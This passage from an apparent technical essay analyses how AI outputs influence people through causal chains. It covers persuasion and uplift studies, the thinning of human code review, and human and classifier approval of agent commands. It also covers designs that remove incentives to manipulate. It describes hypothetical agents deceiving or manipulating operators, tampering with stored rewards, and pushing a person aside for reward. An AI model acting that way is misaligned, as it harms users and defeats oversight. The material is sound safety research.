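Information does put some limit on probabilities. By a standard result called Pinsker's inequality, if the system chooses between two answers with equal odds and the answer shares I bits with the outcome, switching answers changes the probability of any event by at most

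$\sqrt{2 \ln 2 \cdot I}$

For the 0.007 bits above, the limit is about 0.10, and the true difference is 0.32 − 0.23 = 0.09. But the limit scales with the square root of the information, so cutting the information to a quarter only halves the limit. For the fatal answer, the limit is 0.026, or 26 times the real risk. If the concern is the probability of a bad outcome, bounding that probability directly makes more sense.

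### How much difference each link lets through

Total variation distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event:

$d_{TV}(P,Q) = \max_E |P(E) - Q(E)| = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_x |P(x) - Q(x)|$

Each link in a chain shrinks this distance by at least a certain factor. The mathematician Roland Dobrushin showed in 1956 how to find it: compare the output distributions for every pair of inputs, and take the largest distance. For the link from belief to action, this Dobrushin coefficient is

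$\eta_C = \max_{b,\,b'} d_{TV}\big(P(C \mid b),\, P(C \mid b')\big)$

In the medicines example, each variable has only two values, so the coefficients are the differences in the table: 0.6, 0.3 and 0.5. Along a chain they multiply:

$d_{TV}\big(P(W \mid a),\, P(W \mid a')\big) \leq 0.6 \times 0.3 \times 0.5 = 0.09$

We can see why by pairing each reader who gets "safe" with one who gets "unsafe", matching beliefs in as many pairs as possible. The beliefs differ in 60% of pairs. Readers with the same belief are equally likely to take both drugs, so we can also match their actions. Among the pairs whose beliefs differ, the best matching leaves 30% acting differently, which is 18% of all pairs. Half of those, or 9% of all pairs, then have different mornings.

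The bound is exact here because every variable has two values. With more values, the bound can be too high, because the answers may not produce the two beliefs that would change her actions most.

*Bounds on Maximal Leakage over Bayesian Networks* (2025) concerns maximal leakage, a related measure of how much better someone could guess the input after seeing the output. If a coin toss decides the answer, a guess without evidence is right 50% of the time. Someone who knows how the reader felt in the morning can guess correctly 54.5% of the time, which is 1.09 times as often. The maximal leakage is the logarithm of that ratio, about 0.12 bits.

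### When the multiplication fails

The product is a guarantee only under conditions that developers can easily miss. Either the question has to be fixed, or each factor has to take its largest value across all questions. Each factor also has to cover every possible answer, including untested ones. With free text, the first factor could be close to 1, because some wording might persuade nearly everyone. The later factors may rise too. If the text can mention a third drug, B has to include beliefs about that drug, and some of them may affect what the reader does far more than a belief that two drugs are safe together.

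Hidden differences between readers are an even bigger problem. Suppose 10% of readers are suggestible. They believe whatever they read, always act on their beliefs, and become ill exactly when they take both drugs. For the other 90%, the result at each link is the same whatever happened before. Testing each link separately would give a factor of 0.1, and the product over the three links would be 0.001. But the same people respond at every link, so changing the answer changes the outcome for 10% of readers, a hundred times more than the product allows. The structural causal influence model rules this out by assuming that the random terms are independent, which is a strong assumption about people. If the developers can identify the suggestible readers, they can calculate the effect for each group and then average. Otherwise, a safe factor has to cover the most responsive readers, which here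 means a factor of 1 at every link.

The graph may also contain a path that avoids one of the links. Polyanskiy and Wu prove a bound that holds for any acyclic graph. If each node after the decision is kept with a probability equal to its factor and otherwise deleted, the total variation distance is at most the probability that a directed path from the decision to the outcome survives.

In the medicines chain, the path survives only if B, C and W all do, which again gives 0.09. If the reader lies awake worrying, her belief also affects her morning directly, which adds the arrow B → W. A path then survives whenever B and W do, whether or not C does, so the weak link from belief to action no longer lowers the limit, which rises to at least 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3. It may be higher, because W's factor now has to cover changes in belief as well as in what she takes.

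### Many readers

A 9% effect on one reader soon becomes a near-certain effect on someone. Suppose 50 people read the same answer and respond independently, and switching the answer would change the outcome for each of them with probability 0.09. The probability that at least one outcome would change is

$1 - 0.91^{50} \approx 0.99$

Polyanskiy and Wu prove that the same expression is an upper limit on the total variation distance between the two complete sets of 50 outcomes. This limit holds even if the system learns each reader's outcome before answering the next reader, provided every reader responds to her own answer with fresh randomness. It no longer applies if a newspaper reprints the answer or the readers discuss their answers with each other.

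The limit of 0.99 on the distance is loose. If 32% of readers are unwell after one answer and 23% after the other, a direct calculation gives a distance of about 0.5. Someone who saw only the 50 outcomes would often be unsure which answer the readers had received, even though the answer had almost certainly made a difference to at least one of them.

When there are many readers, the number affected is more informative than the chance of affecting at least one. With 50 readers, choosing "safe" instead of "unsafe" makes 50 × 0.09 = 4.5 more people unwell on average, and with a million readers it makes 90,000 more unwell. Averages add even if the readers influence one another's chances, so these totals are correct as long as the choice still raises each reader's chance of being unwell by 0.09.

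### From probability to expected harm

If a harm h lies between a minimum and a maximum, the expected harm under two distributions can differ by at most the range times the total variation distance:

$|\mathbb{E}_P[h] - \mathbb{E}_Q[h]| \leq (h_{\max} - h_{\min})\; d_{TV}(P,Q)$

If the worst outcome for a reader is 10 days of illness and the best is none, the choice of answer changes her expected illness by at most 10 × 0.09 = 0.9 days. For 50 readers, the individual limits add up to 45 days. Applying the formula to the whole group at once gives a limit of 500 × 0.99 = 495 days, which is also correct but much less useful.

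Total variation distance limits the expected harm an answer can add only if harm has a maximum. An answer could add a probability of 0.001 to an outcome a million or a billion times worse than illness, and the distance would be 0.001 either way. Real harms have a maximum, but it may be too large to give a useful limit. If nobody can rule out that an answer contributes to a catastrophe that kills everyone, the maximum is about 8 billion deaths, and a distance of 0.09 allows up to 720 million additional expected deaths. No one would consider this a realistic estimate for a question about two drugs. To get a useful figure, the developers have to argue separately that the answer can't contribute to such a catastrophe, or that it changes the probability of one by far less than 0.09.

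### Measuring reach from the outside

So far the calculations have needed a figure for every link. Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner (2022), in *Performative Power*, measure the total effect instead. They wanted a test of how much power a digital platform has over its users, for competition authorities that struggle to define the relevant market. Let 𝒰 be the group of users, and F the set of changes the platform could make. Each user u has an outcome z(u) now, and would have the outcome $z_f(u)$ if the platform made change f. The platform's performative power is the largest average change it could cause:

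$P = \sup_{f \in F} \dfrac{1}{|\mathcal{U}|} \sum_{u \in \mathcal{U}} \mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{dist}(z(u),\, z_f(u))\big]$

In the medicines example, F could contain every version of the system that the developers might deploy, and z could record whether a reader takes both drugs. An investigator can apply the definition without knowing how the answer leads to the action. Hardt and colleagues point out that the investigator doesn't need to know what the firm is trying to maximise either.

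P is a maximum over all possible changes, and an experiment tests only some of them, so any measured effect is a lower bound on P. A large effect proves that the system has a lot of influence, but a small one may only mean that the experimenters tried the wrong answers. A lower bound is enough for a regulator trying to prove that a firm is powerful, but a developer trying to prove that a system is harmless needs an upper bound, which depends on assumptions such as the factors above.

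Mendler-Dünner, Carovano and Hardt (2024), in *An engine not a camera*, measured influence in online search with a browser extension they built, which randomly rearranges results in the background to imitate updates to the search algorithm. The survey *Performative Prediction* (2023) reports that consistently moving the first result down can distort its traffic by up to 66%.

To turn this into power over a website's total traffic, the survey includes a thought experiment. Suppose 80% of a site's search referrals come from Google, and 70% of those arrive while the site is among the top two results. The effect in second place is assumed to be a fifth smaller, and the calculation cautiously uses this smaller effect for both places:

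$0.8 \times 0.7 \times (0.8 \times 0.66) \approx 0.30$

Google could then influence about 30% of the traffic. Like the upper bound for the medicines chain, this figure is a product of fractions, but it is a lower bound because it leaves out any effect on visitors the experiment didn't cover.

Generalizing from an experiment on individual users to the whole population assumes that users don't affect one another. That is plausible for clicks over a short period, because people rarely see what others click on, but less plausible for decisions about medicines. If one reader tells her sister what the system said, an experiment that gives the two of them different answers will underestimate the effect of giving everyone the same answer.

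Hardt and colleagues also study how power depends on the market, in a simple model where people adapt to a firm's predictions. A monopoly has the most power, and a firm gains power if it can tailor its decisions to individuals. When two competing firms offer perfect substitutes, neither has any power. Readers who can easily consult a second medicines system might likewise be harder to influence. But if both systems run on the same underlying model, they will tend to make the same mistakes, so the second opinion will not be independent of the first.

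### When an experiment leaves a range

Performative power averages the change in each person's outcome, but nobody can observe how the same reader feels the next morning after each of two different answers. A trial can show that 32% of readers are unwell after "safe" and 23% after "unsafe", but the fraction of readers whose outcome depends on the answer could still be anything from 9% to 55%.

If every affected reader is one whom "safe" makes ill, the fraction is 9%. At the other extreme, "safe" makes 32% of readers ill who would have been well after "unsafe", and "unsafe" makes a different 23% ill who would have been well after "safe". In general, if an event has probability $p_1$ after one answer and $p_0$ after the other, the fraction F of people for whom the answer makes a difference satisfies

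$|p_1 - p_0| \;\leq\; F \;\leq\; \min(p_1 + p_0,\; 2 - p_1 - p_0)$

Statisticians call a quantity like F partially identified, because perfect data would narrow it to a range but not to a single number. The earlier pair of models, in which readers either ignore the answer or split between believing it and believing the opposite, is the extreme case, because both probabilities are one half and F could therefore be anything from 0 to 1.

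Assumptions can narrow the range of possible values for F. If no reader does the opposite of what she reads, F is exactly 9%. That assumption is questionable for medicines, since some people distrust anything a computer tells them. Giving each reader both answers on different days doesn't determine F either, because she may remember the first one.

The 9% difference, which an experiment can measure, is enough to show how the system's choice affects the total number of people who fall ill. If the developers want to know how many individuals the choice helps or harms, they need F, which could be six times higher.

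### The strength of an incentive

A natural measure of the strength of an instrumental control incentive on belief is how much the expected score changes when only the reader's belief responds to a different answer d:

$\big|\,\mathbb{E}[S_{B_d}] - \mathbb{E}[S]\,\big|$

In the original rating example, the answer's effect on the rating through the reader's belief was 0.1. Developers could measure it because the answer affected the rating only through belief. When the answer can also affect the rating by another route, the calculation combines the reader's belief after one answer with her other reactions to a different answer, so an experiment alone is no longer enough.

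If no third factor links the reader's belief to her rating, developers can combine the results of two experiments. One measures how often each belief b occurs after the alternative answer d. The other measures the average score for the original answer a when the reader holds belief b:

$\mathbb{E}[S_{B_d}] = \sum_b P(B_d = b)\;\mathbb{E}\big[S \mid do(A = a,\, B = b)\big]$

The formula can fail if the answer also changes something that affects both the belief and the rating. As an invented example, let the answer affect the reader's mood. Cheerful readers believe the drugs are safe, and anxious readers believe they aren't. A reader gives a good rating whenever her belief fits her mood, so normally every answer scores 1. Now compare two models:

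- In the steady model, half of all readers are cheerful and half are anxious, whatever they read.
- In the reactive model, a plain answer cheers up half of the readers and worries the other half, and a slanted answer does the reverse.

Developers could randomise the answers, and even set moods and beliefs directly, and still get the same results under both models. The models differ on what would happen if a reader got the plain answer and kept the mood it gives her, but held the belief she would have had after the slanted one. In the steady model, that is the belief she already has, so the score stays at 1, whereas in the reactive model the belief clashes with her mood and the score falls to 0. The incentive on belief is therefore absent from the steady model and as strong as possible in the reactive one, yet no experiment can distinguish the two models.

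Further assumptions can help in some cases. Carey cites 2022 work on recommenders in which Carroll and colleagues estimate a user's hidden opinions from gradual shifts in her behaviour over many interactions. The accuracy of the estimate depends on the accuracy of the assumed model of how opinions change.

It can be easier to put an upper limit on what a system could gain by changing people. Hardt and colleagues compare two ways for a firm to choose a predictive model. It can learn from existing data, as if its predictions had no effect on anyone, or it can also take into account how people will respond. They prove that the second approach reduces the firm's expected loss by at most

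$4\,L\,P$

where P is performative power and L is the most that the loss can change when a data point moves by one unit. The 4 comes from comparing the data the firm learned from with the data that each of the two models would produce. Either pair of datasets can be up to 2P apart, because each dataset is within P of the current one, and the proof makes the comparison twice. If L = 1 and P = 0.02, steering people can save the firm at most 0.08.

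The proof also works with the distance between the overall distributions of data in place of the changes to each individual. Experiments can measure this distance for any model the firm deploys. It is never larger than the average individual change, so it can also give a tighter limit. But the firm still has to bound the distance for every model it might deploy, including those it hasn't tried.

A low limit doesn't remove the incentive, because an optimal policy takes any available gain, however small. But a half-trained system may be less likely to find a gain that is much smaller than the noise in its score.

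## People and software that act on the output

The earlier table for the medicines chain used invented figures for how far an answer changes a reader's belief, and how far that belief changes what she takes. In 2026, several research teams measured links of this kind with real people and real systems. The strength of a link depends heavily on who or what receives the text:

- A reader who checks compares the answer with another source, such as the leaflet in the box, and doesn't act on the answer if the two disagree.
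- A reader who defers does what the answer says.
- A program executes the output unread, like the pharmacy computer that dispenses both drugs whenever the answer is "safe".

In all three cases a directed path runs from the answer to the outcome, so the descendant rule treats them alike. They differ in how often correct and wrong answers are acted on. The program always acts on both, and the deferring reader nearly always does. The checking reader acts on most correct answers and few wrong ones. A reader who ignored every answer would act on no wrong ones, but would have no reason to use the system.

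### Belief and payment

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four preregistered experiments with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 participants. The first three measured the link from text to belief, A → B. Each participant rated their agreement with a UK policy proposal from 0 to 100, exchanged messages with an AI system or a human persuader without being told which, and then rated their agreement again. A control group chatted with an AI system about a neutral topic.

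In the first two experiments, the AI systems moved attitudes by 13.9 points more than the neutral chat did. Competitive debaters, who had all reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, moved attitudes by 8.3 points. After two four-hour sessions studying the AI that had beaten them, they moved attitudes by 9.7 points.

The inequality that limits expected harm implies that if belief shifts by 13.9 points on a 100-point scale, the total variation distance between the two distributions of belief is at least 0.139. The link's factor is therefore at least 0.139, and it could be higher because other instructions to the AI might have moved people further.

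The fourth experiment followed the path from text to action, A → B → C. Claude Opus 4.6 or a professional canvasser talked to participants about Save the Children, and the participants then chose how much of a £1 bonus to give to the charity. Compared with a neutral conversation, the AI raised the average donation by 21.3 pence, and the canvassers, whose firm had raised money for the charity for seven years, raised it by 6.6 pence. But giving part of a £1 bonus is a much smaller decision than taking a medicine.

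Worryingly, accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with persuasion. The share of a partner's claims that were false also had almost no correlation (0.05) with participants' sense that the partner had lied or made things up. These results suggest that readers fail to check claims, which strong influence alone would not show, since good arguments ought to persuade people.

Hackenburg and colleagues also tested restricting the output by limiting one group of AI persuaders to messages of about 50 words, sent after a delay of about 90 seconds, to match the debaters. The number of checkable claims per conversation fell from about 37 to 12, and the AI's advantage over the coached debaters disappeared. The restriction removed about 4 of the 14 points of influence but did not change the causal influence diagram. An AI that persuades as well as a coached debater still has plenty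 of influence.

Among participants who answered a follow-up survey five to ten months later, the effect on attitudes had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The effect on donations was no longer detectable after about four and a half months. This is somewhat reassuring for political opinions, which people can revise before they vote, but it doesn't help a reader who takes both drugs right away.

### Checking and deferring

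The same person may check an AI's advice in one situation and defer to it in another. Shaw and Nave, in *Thinking-Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, gave 1,372 people reasoning puzzles with access to an AI assistant, and randomised whether its advice was right. Participants' accuracy rose and fell with the quality of the advice. PsyPost's *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to cognitive surrender, study finds* reports that they rejected faulty advice 20% of the time, and 42% when they had an incentive to answer correctly.

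*AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports a similar result from five experiments in which the AI's advice was usually wrong. When participants weren't paid for accuracy, those with access to the AI answered more questions than those without it but got fewer right, so some must have given up correct answers they could have reached alone. When the experimenters paid for accuracy, participants relied on the AI less and overrode it more often.

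A patient asking about her own medicines has more at stake than someone solving puzzles for a study, which should make her more careful. But she can't work out whether drugs interact by thinking harder, as she might with a puzzle, so she needs to check a leaflet or ask a pharmacist.

### Physical work

In other tasks the reader wants to follow the text but can't turn it into a result. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience for an eight-week trial. The participants worked on five tasks that model how to build a virus from a known genetic sequence. Hong and colleagues randomly assigned 77 of them to use language models and the internet, and the other 76 to use the internet alone. The models came from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and ran without safety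 classifiers.

Four of the 77 participants with language models (5.2%) completed the core sequence of three tasks, as did five of the 76 without (6.6%). The trial showed no effect along the whole path from text to finished work, A → B → C → W. Participants without the models used ordinary web searches, so the comparison estimates what the models add to what people can already find.

The models may still have made a difference that the trial did not detect. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% and 40%, but there were so few successes that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The 95% interval for the ratio of the success rate with models to the rate without them runs from 0.24 to 2.62. If the true rate without models is 6.6%, the rate with them could be anywhere from under 2% to about 17%.

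After seeing the results, Hong and colleagues combined the data from all five tasks in a statistical model. They estimated that access to language models makes success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely, but the 95% interval, from 0.74 to 2.62, includes both no effect and a lower chance of success. Participants with access to models did get further through the procedures, with higher completion rates at 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked.

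Some of the difficulty came from the answers. For one task, the models often gave incorrect genetic sequences and recommended the wrong materials, and Hong and colleagues suggest that novices may not know enough to spot such errors. Much of the remaining difficulty came from the manual skill required. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single language model, perhaps because a video can show how to handle cells.

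A reader's lack of skill weakens the link from instructions to results, whether or not the instructions are correct. It offers no protection against skilled readers, and connecting the model to automated laboratory equipment could bypass this limit entirely. Hong and colleagues warn against using their result to estimate what models could do with such tools.

Novices benefit much more from language models when the work is done entirely on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), access to language models raised novices' accuracy from about 5% to over 17%, and the odds of a correct answer were about four times as high (4.16, with an interval from 2.63 to 6.87). On a set of long-form virology questions, however, novices did about equally well with and without models.

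### Code and its reviewers

Software companies usually have a check between writing code and using it. A developer submits a proposed change, called a pull request, and a colleague reviews it before it is merged into the product. In a graph, the reviewer's decision R lies between the code and the merge M:

A → R → M

He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, studied what happened to this check at a mid-sized company that had set out to double its output with AI. Their data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. By the end of that period, the company labelled about 90% of its pull requests as AI-authored.

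| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Volume of pull requests | 1 | 3.1 |
| Number of reviewers | 1 | 1.5 |
| Pull requests with any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Pull requests with a written human comment | 39% | 21% |
| Pull requests with an automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

If the volumes and percentages start from about the same date, there were 310 pull requests afterwards for every 100 before. The number with a written comment rose from 39 to about 65, so people were doing more reviewing. But the number that no colleague had reviewed rose from 11 to about 99. For those pull requests, a path from A to M bypasses R, so {R} is no longer a cut set. The developer who submitted the code may have read it, but the figures don't show how carefully.

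The same arithmetic applies to a pharmacist who checks the medicines system's answers. Suppose the system gives 1,000 answers a day, 50 of them wrong, and she checks every answer and catches 80% of the mistakes. Ten wrong answers reach readers. If the system then gives 3,000 answers a day and she can check only half of them, 75 of the 150 wrong answers go unchecked and she misses another 15. Tripling the output has increased the number of wrong answers that reach readers ninefold, to 90.

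At the software company, however, mistakes did not visibly increase. The share of pull requests that reversed earlier changes stayed about the same, and developers were no more likely to follow AI-authored code with a bug fix than with a new feature. He and colleagues take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but note that such measures miss many defects and outages. The automated reviewers may have caught what people would have caught, or the code may have been good enough that less review did little harm.

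The study estimates a causal effect for a different arrow, from a developer's use of AI to the number of pull requests the developer submits. Its main estimate is a 46% increase at the level of use in April 2026. The size of that effect is uncertain because developers chose when to start using the tools and how much to use them. The review figures only describe what happened at one company.

### Approving commands

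Coding agents can also run commands on a user's computer, and many ask for permission first. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of the company's own agent approve 97% of these requests but reject 39% of the plans it proposes. A high approval rate could simply mean that most commands are safe, so Anthropic commissioned an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through each session, the experimenters replaced the text of one request with a clearly dangerous command.

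Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests, so people who checked at first deferred more as the session went on. An automated classifier blocked 89% of the same commands and didn't get worse during a session. Anthropic published these results to justify replacing most approval requests with the classifier, and the testers' own files weren't at risk. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) reports an experiment that wasn't meant to promote a product. Its participants did better but still approved 40% of the actions that overstepped the agent's authority.

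Some users don't check the output at all. Anthropic found that 25% of interactive sessions start with permission requests switched off, so the computer receives the output and executes it without anyone reading it first. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports about agents and users' files, and 80 of them involved actions that users had allowed in advance.

Even a careful user may be unable to check what a command will do, because approval requests typically show the command and not its effect on her files. A short, routine-looking command can run a script whose contents she never sees. The diagram would still show a person between the command and its execution, but her decision can't depend on what the script does.

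A checker can also be software, like the classifier. It doesn't tire, but it may let the same kind of dangerous command through every time. If developers train an agent on tasks that it can complete only with the classifier's approval, the classifier's verdict lies on the path from the command to the score. The graph then admits an instrumental control incentive on that verdict, as it would on a human reviewer's.

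### Why there is no general factor

These results can't go directly into the product bound for a chain, which requires the largest effect that any output could have at each link. Hackenburg and colleagues measured average changes of opinion under particular instructions, Hong and colleagues compared access to a model with web searches, and He and colleagues counted pull requests. Multiplying a persuasion figure by a laboratory figure would also combine results from different people, since the survey participants who changed their minds about a policy were not the novices trying to grow cells.

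Within a single task, the result can change with message length, the reward for accuracy, the number of requests a user has already seen, or the model. Hong and colleagues' participants started with models available in June 2025 and gained access to GPT-5 six weeks into the study. A newer model might correct the faulty genetic sequences without improving anyone's manual skill, so nobody can update the 1.42 figure from the rise in benchmark scores since then.

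Separating the effect of a new model from changes in how people use it is difficult even with good data. He and colleagues tried to do this for three model releases. As a test, they added a fake release in August 2025, the month before the first real one. It appeared to have as large an effect as the real releases, because the company's use of AI was growing so fast that almost any date would have looked like a turning point.

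Developers who need a figure for the medicines system therefore have to measure it with their own model and readers, and measure it again when either changes. Until they have evidence that a recipient checks the answers, the cautious assumption is that she acts on all of them, as the pharmacy computer does.

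## Training objectives that remove the reason to influence a variable

If readers may act on every answer, developers can't count on a weak causal link to keep the effects small, but they can change what the system gains from those effects. An instrumental control incentive on a variable requires a path from the decision to that variable and another from the variable to the score. Several proposed training methods leave the first path open and cut the second. The reader still sees the answer and may act on it, but the system can't score higher by influencing her.

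### Scoring only the answers nobody reads

Researchers often call an AI that can only answer questions an oracle. If its score depends on whether its predictions come true, it has a reason to make them come true, as in the earlier example of a company that goes bankrupt because a respected system predicted it. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, proposed a counterfactual oracle, which can earn a reward only when nobody reads its answer:

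1. The oracle writes its answer, and a random draw decides whether to erase it.
2. Usually the answer survives. The oracle gets a reward of 0 and shuts down, and only then do people read what it wrote.
3. Occasionally the draw erases the answer. Nobody ever reads it, and an automated system waits to see what happens and scores the answer against the outcome.

Suppose the medicines system has to forecast the probability that a reader will be unwell in the morning. If the developers compare every forecast with how she actually feels, the diagram is

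A → B → C → W → S, with a further arrow A → S

The graph admits an instrumental control incentive on her belief, what she takes and how she feels. The system might, for instance, improve its score by scaring her into a more predictable choice. If the developers score only erased forecasts, the outcome that counts is W₀, which is how a reader feels when she has seen no forecast:

A → B → C → W, and separately A → S ← W₀

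The diagram has no path from the answer to W₀ or from W to the score, so the system no longer has an incentive to influence the belief, action or outcome.

An ordinary diagram with one copy of each variable would not show this. The answer affects W when people read it, and W affects the score when nobody does, so the diagram needs both arrows even though the two effects never occur together. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) notes that earlier work drew the design as a twin diagram instead.

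To see what the oracle will answer, let F be the quantity to forecast and o the forecast, and let $I_E$ be 1 after an erasure and 0 otherwise. A common choice of reward is

$R = -I_E\,(F - o)^2, \qquad \mathbb{E}[R] = -P(E)\;\mathbb{E}\big[(F - o)^2 \mid E\big]$

Nobody reads o after an erasure, so o can't change F in the cases that are scored. The best forecast is therefore $\mathbb{E}[F \mid E]$, the average value of F when nobody sees the forecast. Making erasures rarer shrinks the expected reward but doesn't change the best forecast. The draw that decides erasure must be independent of the forecast, because an oracle that could influence the draw would avoid erasure. Under this formula, only erased forecasts can lose marks, and they usually do.

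The design makes the forecasts people read less accurate. Armstrong and O'Rourke trained a small neural network to forecast the profits of 26 fictional companies, which ranged from 0 to 25 when the forecast was erased before anyone saw it. Publishing a forecast changed a company's profit to 70% of what it would otherwise have been plus 60% of the forecast, so a company that would otherwise have made 6 made 7.8 after a forecast of 6. The network's error fell to zero on erased forecasts but not on published ones. A forecast of 10.5 for the same company would have been exactly right (0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 10.5 = 10.5), and an oracle scored on published forecasts would have had an incentive to give it.

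This kind of inaccuracy is welcome in warnings. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* points out that people who ask an oracle about future risks want predictions that prevent themselves from coming true. If a forecast of illness persuades a reader not to take a drug and she stays well, the forecast was wrong because she acted on it. The counterfactual oracle loses no reward by giving such a forecast.

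The questions must have answers that an automated system can mark, and the oracle must have no way to manipulate that system. The oracle also learns only from erased answers, so if the developers erase one answer in 100, it learns from only 1% of its questions. In Armstrong and O'Rourke's example, the oracle's opinion of a medical treatment is useful only if someone actually tries the treatment after an erasure. For the medicines system, some readers would have to take both drugs without advice, which is hard to justify if the combination may be dangerous. After an erasure, the developers can't put the same question to a second oracle and read that answer instead, because the first oracle would then be predicting outcomes that the second one influences.

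The same paper proposes a low-bandwidth oracle, which picks from a list of answers that people already consider safe. Its reward depends on answers that people read, so it can still bring about what it predicts. Armstrong and O'Rourke therefore recommend it for questions where the best answer stays the best once people know it. They also want developers to settle the reward for each answer before asking the next question. Otherwise two oracles could each supply half of a harmful message, and both could gain when someone reads the whole message.

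### Ending the episode before the door opens

*Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2019) describes a setup meant to prevent an agent from gaining power in the outside world and using it to control its own rewards. The agent runs on a computer in a locked, sealed room with a human operator. It prints text on a screen, and she types replies and rewards. When she presses the button to leave, the agent gets 0 for any remaining steps and the episode ends. The door opens only after that, so the episode's rewards are already settled. The agent chooses its actions to maximise reward in the current episode alone.

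Imagine the medicines reader in that room, rating answers on each visit. An agent that maximised all its future ratings would have a path to them through the outside world:

A → B → C → W → S₂

Here S₂ is a rating she gives on a later visit. If the agent maximises only this visit's rating, S₁, then S₂ becomes an ordinary node and the one path to the score is

A → B → S₁

Whatever she does at home comes too late to affect S₁. This is the graph for scoring by rating, and the door guarantees that the rating comes before the consequences.

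The agent still has an incentive to influence the operator's belief, because it gains by being convincing. Cohen and colleagues accept that answers will be correct only to the extent that the operator can recognise correctness. They don't regard deceiving her as a dangerous failure, because developers can keep adjusting the system until it works as intended. That seems too relaxed for questions about medicines, because an operator who is deceived goes home and takes the drugs.

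Besides a sealed room, the design needs an agent whose beliefs match the diagram. The agent has to learn how its world works, and it can't tell from experience whether its reward is the number the operator types or the number stored in the computer's memory, because the two have always agreed. If it came to believe its reward was the stored number, it might try to trick the operator into starting a process, after she left the room, that would eventually alter the memory. The developers' diagram doesn't include that path. Cohen and colleagues conclude that good properties of a diagram don't immediately guarantee good behaviour.

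Their solution is to favour models of the world that need little memory during an episode. A model that keeps track of events outside while the door is shut has to store more than one that leaves them until the door opens. Before it sees any data, the agent gives a model that needs ℓ memory cells a weight proportional to

$\beta^{\ell}, \qquad 0 < \beta < 1$

With β = 0.5, ten extra cells make a model about 1,000 times less likely. When two models fit the data equally well, this initial weight determines which is more likely.

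A model is benign if, in that model, nothing the agent does in an episode can affect that episode's reward through the outside world. Cohen and colleagues prove that as β approaches 0, the probability that the agent eventually uses only benign models approaches 1. The proof assumes that any sufficiently accurate model that isn't benign needs more memory than a perfectly accurate one. They offer indirect empirical evidence for this assumption. Among programs that scored above the median on a public reinforcement learning leaderboard, memory use rose with the size of the environment.

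The theorem offers no protection in the early episodes. Nobody could run the agent as described, because it would have to simulate the entire world and many alternatives to it. In principle, it would learn to earn at least as much reward as a human mentor, while consulting the mentor less and less often. A practical version would be limited to tasks that a person in a closed room can judge before leaving.

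### Scoring as if the variable had not moved

Path-specific objectives remove an incentive by calculation, without erasing answers or locking doors. Farquhar and colleagues designed them for what they call delicate variables, which are easy to manipulate and hard to write a reward for. A user's opinions are delicate in this sense, because designers may not know which opinions would be better, or may think it wrong to choose. If Z is the delicate variable, the original graph contains

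A → Z → S and A → S

The designers pick a default action ā and estimate the value Z would have had after it. They then score every action a as if Z had that value:

$U_{a,\,Z_{\bar a}}$

This training score is a nested counterfactual like the one that defines an instrumental control incentive. Because $Z_{\bar a}$ doesn't depend on the action taken, the score is calculated as if the arrow from A to Z were missing, although the action still affects Z in the real world. The system can therefore raise its score only through A → S.

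In the recommender example from the first section, a political post stirs the user up and gets 4 clicks, while an apolitical post leaves her calm and gets 1, so an ordinary system shows political posts. Suppose the default is an apolitical post, and a calm user would click on a political one 0.5 times on average. If the system scores each post as though she stayed calm, the political post gets 0.5 and the apolitical post gets 1, so it shows apolitical posts and gives up 3 clicks per user. But if a calm user would click on a political post twice, the system would still show it and stir her up.

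The method also needs a path to the score that avoids the protected variable. When the developers score the medicines system by rating, the only path from answer to score runs through belief (A → B → S). With belief held at what a plain answer would produce, plain and slanted answers both score 0.5, so training can't favor either. The fact-checker's 0.2 deduction for slanted answers adds a path that bypasses belief. Plain answers then score 0.5 and slanted ones 0.3.

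Farquhar and colleagues' own example shows how much reward an agent may have to give up. The agent is trying to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long way round earns 1, and a short cut earns 10, but someone is standing on the short cut beside a river. An ordinary agent barges the person into the water, takes the short cut and earns 10. An agent scored as if it couldn't move the person goes the long way and earns 1. If the person has already fallen in for some other reason, it takes the short cut. (It has no reason to help them out.)

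Choosing the default poses much the same difficulty as choosing the baseline for an impact measure. When effects unfold over more than one step, experiments alone can't determine the values designers need. Farquhar and colleagues suggest three approximations: simulating what would happen under a trusted policy, writing down a rule for how the variable normally changes, or freezing it at its current value. Each removes the incentive from the training score even if the estimate is poor. For the result to be safe, the variable must also be stable, as defined earlier, so that effects the system isn't seeking are unlikely to do harm.

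### Learners that change their own future inputs

All three designs specify a score that an optimal policy can't raise through certain effects. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, tested whether a learner might come to exploit such effects anyway. They studied learners that can change the data they later receive, such as a recommender that drives away users whose clicks are hard to predict. In their terms, an incentive to change the data is present if doing so would improve performance. The incentive is hidden if the learning method wouldn't find this behaviour even with unlimited training, and revealed if it would.

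In one test, a learner repeatedly plays a game against its own previous move, with these rewards:

| | Defect now | Cooperate now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected last round | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated last round | 0.5 | 0 |

Defecting gives a learner 0.5 more reward in the current round but lowers its reward in the next round by 1. Krueger and colleagues set the learners to maximise only the current reward, so the learners should defect.

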